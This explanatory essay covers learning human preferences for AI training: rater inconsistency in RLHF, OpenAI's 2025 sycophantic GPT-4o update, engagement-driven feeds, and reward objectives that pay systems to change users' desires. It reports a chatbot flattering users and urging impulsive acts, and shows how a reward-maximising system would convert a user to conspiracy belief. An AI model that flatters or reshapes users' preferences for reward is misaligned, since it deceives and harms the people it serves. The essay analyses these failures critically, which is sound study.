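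Better models of error would answer part of the first objection. If an engineer could show that Maria watches videos against her own judgement, the system could help her stop. But someone who wants to hurt himself may not be mistaken about what he wants. The second objection, like Goodin's case against counting the sadist's pleasure, is mostly about what people owe one another. Adapted preferences may also involve no error for an engineer to model.

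A system that acts on people can also change what they want, and Armstrong and Mindermann show how uncertainty about preferences could give it a reason to. Suppose a system gives a 95 per cent probability to Maria's wanting a varied life, which it can improve by 10 units, for an expected gain of 9.5. It gives the other 5 per cent to the possibility that what counts is whatever she can be brought to want. If it could make her want only endless videos, and then satisfy that desire to the value of 300 units, the expected gain would be 15. A system that maximises expected reward would therefore change her desires, even if this did nothing for the life she probably wants.

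Gabriel considers aligning a system with what people would want if they were rational and informed, but objects that such people could still want to harm themselves or others. Aligning it with people's objective interests would deal better with both dangers, but leaves open how to weigh one person's interests against another's. He prefers moral principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, which could let individuals direct a system within limits. Such principles could forbid the system to help a sadist or reshape Maria's tastes, but within those limits it would still need some way to tell whether she would be better off in bed.

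## Training AI on ratings and clicks

Companies that build chatbots mostly learn what people want by asking them to judge the chatbot's answers. A rater might read a request for help with a cover letter and two possible replies, then pick the reply she thinks is better. This is a form of preference learning, which means estimating a reward function from people's behaviour, comparisons or ratings. The usual version for chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps:

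1. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same request.
2. Engineers use the raters' picks to fit a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score.
3. They train the chatbot to write answers that get high scores.

### Turning picks into scores

As *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) explains, engineers commonly link picks to scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

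P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

R(A) is the score of answer A. This is the noisy-rationality formula from the previous section with two options and a λ of 1, so the gap between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their shares of the picks. The gap measures how reliably raters pick one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is for anyone. Suppose 95 in 100 raters pick the answer with the friendlier greeting, and in another comparison 70 in 100 pick the right dose of a medicine over a confidently stated wrong one. The gap is 2.9 for the greeting and only 0.8 for the dose, so training would reward a friendly greeting more than a correct dose.

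### Circles and frames in the training data

The formula gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent preferences that run in a circle. Suppose raters compare each pair of answers 100 times, and pick A over B, B over C and C over A 70 times each. Every answer wins 70 comparisons against one rival and 30 against the other, or 100 out of 200. The best-fitting scores are therefore equal, and the model predicts a 50 per cent chance for every pair. An engineer who saw only the scores would think the raters were indifferent.

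Differences of opinion don't fully explain such a circle. The picks fail Regenwetter and colleagues' test for a mixture of rankings, because 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 is 1.1, which is above the test's limit of 1. Unless the excess is due to chance, some raters probably contradicted themselves.

The scores also depend on which comparisons the company collects. If raters compared A with B three times as often as the other pairs, and still split 70 to 30 on each pair, the formula would rank A first, C second and B last.

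Framing effects cause a similar problem. Suppose the company shows raters the same two answers in two page layouts, and 90 per cent pick A in the first layout but only 30 per cent in the second. If half the ratings come from each layout, A wins 60 per cent of them and gets the higher score. If only 20 per cent come from the first layout, A's share is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 30 = 42 per cent, and B gets the higher score. The chatbot then learns to write more like B, although nobody's reaction to either layout has changed. An engineer who knows which layout each rater saw can fit a separate score for each layout, but still needs a reason to trust one over the other.

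### How consistent raters are

Raters seldom judge the same answer twice, so most datasets can't show whether raters contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets where this can be checked. In one, PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers. The researchers found 683 cases in which a person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 19.9 per cent of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

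Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the two exchanges were identical. In 57 per cent of them, they judged that the rater had no preference to report, as with the greeting. In another 32 per cent, they thought the rater had constructed a preference on the spot. For example, one rater gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. These classifications are plausible, but they are based on what the exchanges were about, and it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether a rater had no preference or wasn't paying attention.

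The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful various requests are. Overall, 35.7 per cent of pairs of similar requests got inconsistent scores, but this includes pairs in which one request really was more harmful than the other. Among pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, 29 per cent of the scores differed by more than 15 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to the same request in different words.

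Less consistent raters tended to be more lenient, rating requests about 13 points less harmful on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased in one direction, so averaging won't remove it. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. They leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

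For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, researchers had people compare answers to their own past requests. When ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. The figure was 74 per cent when they had first called one answer much better, but only 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and the overall figure has at least two explanations:

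- Everyone has a preference but picks the other answer 20 per cent of the time. The two picks then match with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.
- People have a firm preference in 36 per cent of comparisons and toss a mental coin in the rest. The two picks then match with a probability of 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68.

The Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters well if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, most of the picks reflect no preference at all. Asking people twice can't show which explanation is right. Letting them say that they have no preference would help, but *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that datasets of human preferences seldom allow this. The memory study did offer "about the same" as an answer, and people chose it in 18 per cent of the judgements that the researchers kept.

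The wording of instructions also affects raters' judgments. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an experiment in which rewording the guidelines reduced agreement between raters from 0.81 to 0.72 (1 is perfect agreement), although the raters confirmed that the task was the same.

Other tasks produce much steadier ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 answers, and the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.967. They could hardly have agreed so closely if they had rated at random. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80 per cent between raters who compared 300 pairs of answers. Engineers therefore have to measure the rate of inconsistency for each task instead of assuming a standard one.

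Even perfect agreement among raters wouldn't show that they were right. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that longer answers look more helpful and that raters may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a correct one. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate preferences from biases, so raters' choices alone can't show whether people want long answers or are merely impressed by them. Engineers can compare answers of equal length and check the facts, but they are then relying on evidence other than the choices.

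### The flattering chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong.

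OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, it added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

For example, suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 3 points and a flattering one 1 point, while the thumbs signal gives the frank answer 0 and the flattering one 3. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the frank answer wins by 2.4 to 1.4. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 2 to 1.5.

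Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

The users' ratings may have accurately reflected what they liked. Suppose Maria tells the chatbot that she is about to quit her job, and it praises her courage. She gives it a thumbs-up before she has handed in her notice or missed a rent payment. Her rating shows that she enjoyed the answer, but she gave it too early to know whether the answer helped her.

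OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from earlier the same week, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with regrets that appear within weeks. Long-term satisfaction is a less reliable guide if people come to approve of whatever they did, as Goodin's smokers tend to.

This is the company's own early account, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes, which included new ways of using what the chatbot remembered about each user. But it is good evidence that users can approve of a system in tests even when its makers, on reflection, think it is bad for users.

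### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies collect far more clicks than ratings. Their systems typically predict which posts a person will like, share, reply to or linger over, and show those first. This treats engagement as a revealed preference for seeing more of the same.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared what Twitter's algorithm shows people with what they say they want. In February 2023, they collected two sets of posts for each of 806 users: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. They then showed each user the posts in random order and asked whether the user wanted to see posts like them.

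Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall than posts from accounts they followed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than political posts from those accounts. The algorithm also showed them angrier posts and more hostility towards the other political side. So engagement was of some use as a guide to what users wanted, but it was misleading about politics.

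The researchers also simulated a feed that ranked the same posts by users' answers. It contained less anger and hostility overall, mostly because it removed posts from the other side, including attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People may sincerely want a feed like that without being better off or better informed. The result might change with more posts to choose from, since the simulation had only about twenty per user.

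A later study suggests that the type of engagement matters. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and compared these with the values expressed in posts. The correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged 0.30 for posts from accounts the users followed and −0.15 for posts the algorithm promoted.

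Users mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched less well, and for Democrats these posts tended to go slightly against their values, perhaps because people reply to posts they want to argue with. X has reportedly given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An engineer who counts an angry reply as a wish for more such posts misreads the user much as the observer misread Sam when he thought Sam liked wasabi. But Epstein and colleagues haven't tested whether replies caused the mismatch, and a repeat of the study found a slight match for Republicans.

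### When longer sessions are worse

Measuring how long people stay can fail to avoid these problems, even if the company cares only about its users' welfare. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows why by comparing the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

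In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side. She looks at posts one after another. While she is still interested, each post is worth v to her on average, and it costs her W because she could be doing something else. After each post, there is a probability q that she is still interested. Once she has had enough, she wants to leave, but each post has a probability p of drawing her impulsive side on to the next one. The researchers call p the content's "moreishness". If she uses the platform at all, then on average:

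posts per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. She then wants to see five posts on average, and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens if the company makes each post more likely to leave her wanting another, without making the posts any better.

| Moreishness (p) | Posts per session | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
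| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

Sessions keep getting longer until she gains nothing from them, and then she quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only moreishness changes, the longest sessions leave the user with no benefit. But if the company had kept p at 0 and raised q to 0.9 by finding posts that interested her for longer, she would also have seen ten posts per session, and gained 10. The company can't use the length of her sessions to distinguish these two cases.

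Moreish posts aren't always worse for users, because they may also be more enjoyable. In that case, the user's benefit can rise at first as moreishness increases, then fall. A company could use occasional surveys to find out whether its more moreish posts are also more enjoyable.

The model assumes that the forward-looking side's preferences are the user's real ones, which Sugden would dispute. It also assumes that she knows her average gain from a session and stays away if it is negative. A naive user, like the gym members who kept meaning to cancel, might keep opening the app anyway, and the company would get no warning because she would never quit. In the digital addiction experiment, many people restricted their own use when someone helped them set limits, so a company could learn something by offering those limits prominently.

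### Rewards for changing the user

So far, the user's preferences have stayed the same while the system tried to learn them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the system can change them. In the paper's example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want more of them if he came to believe them. He scores a conspiracy video −100 under his original preferences and +100 once he is a believer.

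A system that recommends videos is typically rewarded according to the user's preferences at the time he watches. Suppose Bob scores a harmless video 0, and a conspiracy video −100 at first but 100 once he has been converted. If the first conspiracy video converts him, showing him five gives the system a total reward of −100 + 4 × 100 = 300, while five harmless videos give it 0. The system gets more reward by converting Bob, even though he would have objected beforehand. This can happen even if no engineer intends it and the system has full information about what Bob wants.

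Engineers could instead score everything by Bob's original preferences. That protects him if he starts out sceptical. But if he already believes conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him and get no reward for helping him change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". A therapy chatbot could similarly reinforce a patient's unhealthy habits of thought if it learned them as his preferences.

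The researchers compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either rewarded some kinds of undesirable influence or was so cautious that a system following it would often do nothing. Making the system look less far ahead can reduce its incentive to influence people, but can also create incentives for other kinds of influence.

These results show what the objectives reward, not how often real systems learn to change people. They also don't show that changing someone is always wrong, since the same numbers could apply to a man who hates his first run and comes to love running. Like Voorhoeve's artist who might become a banker, Bob would judge the change differently before and after it, so his preferences alone can't settle whether it was good for him.

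### Proposed replacements for preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues share Gabriel's objections to simply serving people's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), they propose training AI systems to follow the norms of their social roles instead. An AI tutor should meet the standards of a good tutor, and a general assistant those of a good assistant. Everyone affected should have a say in setting those standards.

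They argue that chatbot training already works partly like this. When a company asks raters which answer is more helpful or less harmful, the raters judge how well the answers meet a standard, not what they would want for themselves. A single score can work well enough for a narrow task such as planning a trip, where people can usually say how much extra comfort would justify a longer journey. It works less well for an assistant that helps someone in every part of her life.

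A good assistant would also recognise that some choices are hard. If Priya asked whether to take the bus pass or the £40, it could help her compare the visits with the debt without pretending to know which was better for her. This is an advantage over a system that has to score each option. But a role mainly governs how the assistant should behave, so following it perfectly wouldn't show that Priya was better off. Raters may also understand the standard differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Each rater could apply her own meaning consistently, so repeating the questions wouldn't reveal the difference.

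In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would represent what people care about and why. They object that a preference ranking is the same whether someone puts her career before her relationships because of ambition or social pressure. Instructions in ordinary language can mention values, but don't specify what counts as a value or how to reason from one to another. A thick model should separate lasting values from addictions and passing fads, represent values that people hold collectively, and apply people's reasons for their values to new situations. For instance, an assistant might find out that a user who asks about health wants energy and joy, not the longest possible life.

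This would give an engineer much more information than a record of clicks, but someone still has to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues criticise laundering preferences because, they say, it relies on outside judgements about what a good life is. Their own approach relies on such judgements too, though it makes them more visible. They describe it as "still mostly theoretical".

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that asking people what they want can change what they want, and that any system that interacts with people will affect their preferences. They conclude that engineers should try to govern how those preferences develop. Changes should be ones that people endorse on reflection, based on good information and free from manipulation, and should leave people more able to direct their own lives.

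These conditions would rule out converting Bob with false claims, even if he was glad about it later. They are less useful when a change meets all of them, as the artist's move into banking might. Making a company responsible for how its users' preferences develop is also risky, because the company may profit from some preferences more than others.

### Keeping ratings as evidence

All of these proposals allow engineers to keep using ratings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat them as data from which a system can learn the standards for its role. Ghafouri and colleagues write that training on human feedback "need not be abandoned". They think ratings work reasonably well when raters understand the question in the same way, have stable views and can express them without distortion, as when one answer is clearly better than the other.

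Ratings can also correct other evidence. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared ordinary answers with answers that used personal information about the user. When the researchers told the chatbots to use this information wherever they could, users preferred the ordinary answer in 49 per cent of comparisons and the personalised one in 35 per cent. Automatic judges favoured personalised answers much more often than users did, so without the ratings a company might have concluded that its users wanted more personalisation. Where users had a clear preference, an AI judge predicted it 60 per cent of the time, and a model trained on users' ratings predicted it 73 per cent of the time.

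Combining sources also need not drive users away. Milli and colleagues report that experts from seven content platforms agreed that using survey answers to rank posts can make people more likely to keep using a service. They also cite an experiment in which showing people fewer hostile posts did not reduce their likes and shares. But they caution that the evidence is early, and companies that sell advertising still have a reason to favour whatever keeps people watching.

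A company could improve the ratings themselves by showing some pairs of answers twice, varying the layout at random, and letting raters say that they have no preference. Even a few repeated pairs would show where the ratings are least reliable. Other evidence can cover what the ratings miss. If Maria likes the chatbot's praise for quitting her job, an expert can check whether the answer mentioned her notice period and her rent, and the company can survey her three months later to find out how things turned out. If the expert thinks the answer was reckless but Maria is happily working somewhere else, the company should ask whether the advice was better than it looked or she was just lucky. It would help to look at the answers other people got to the same question and what happened to them afterwards.
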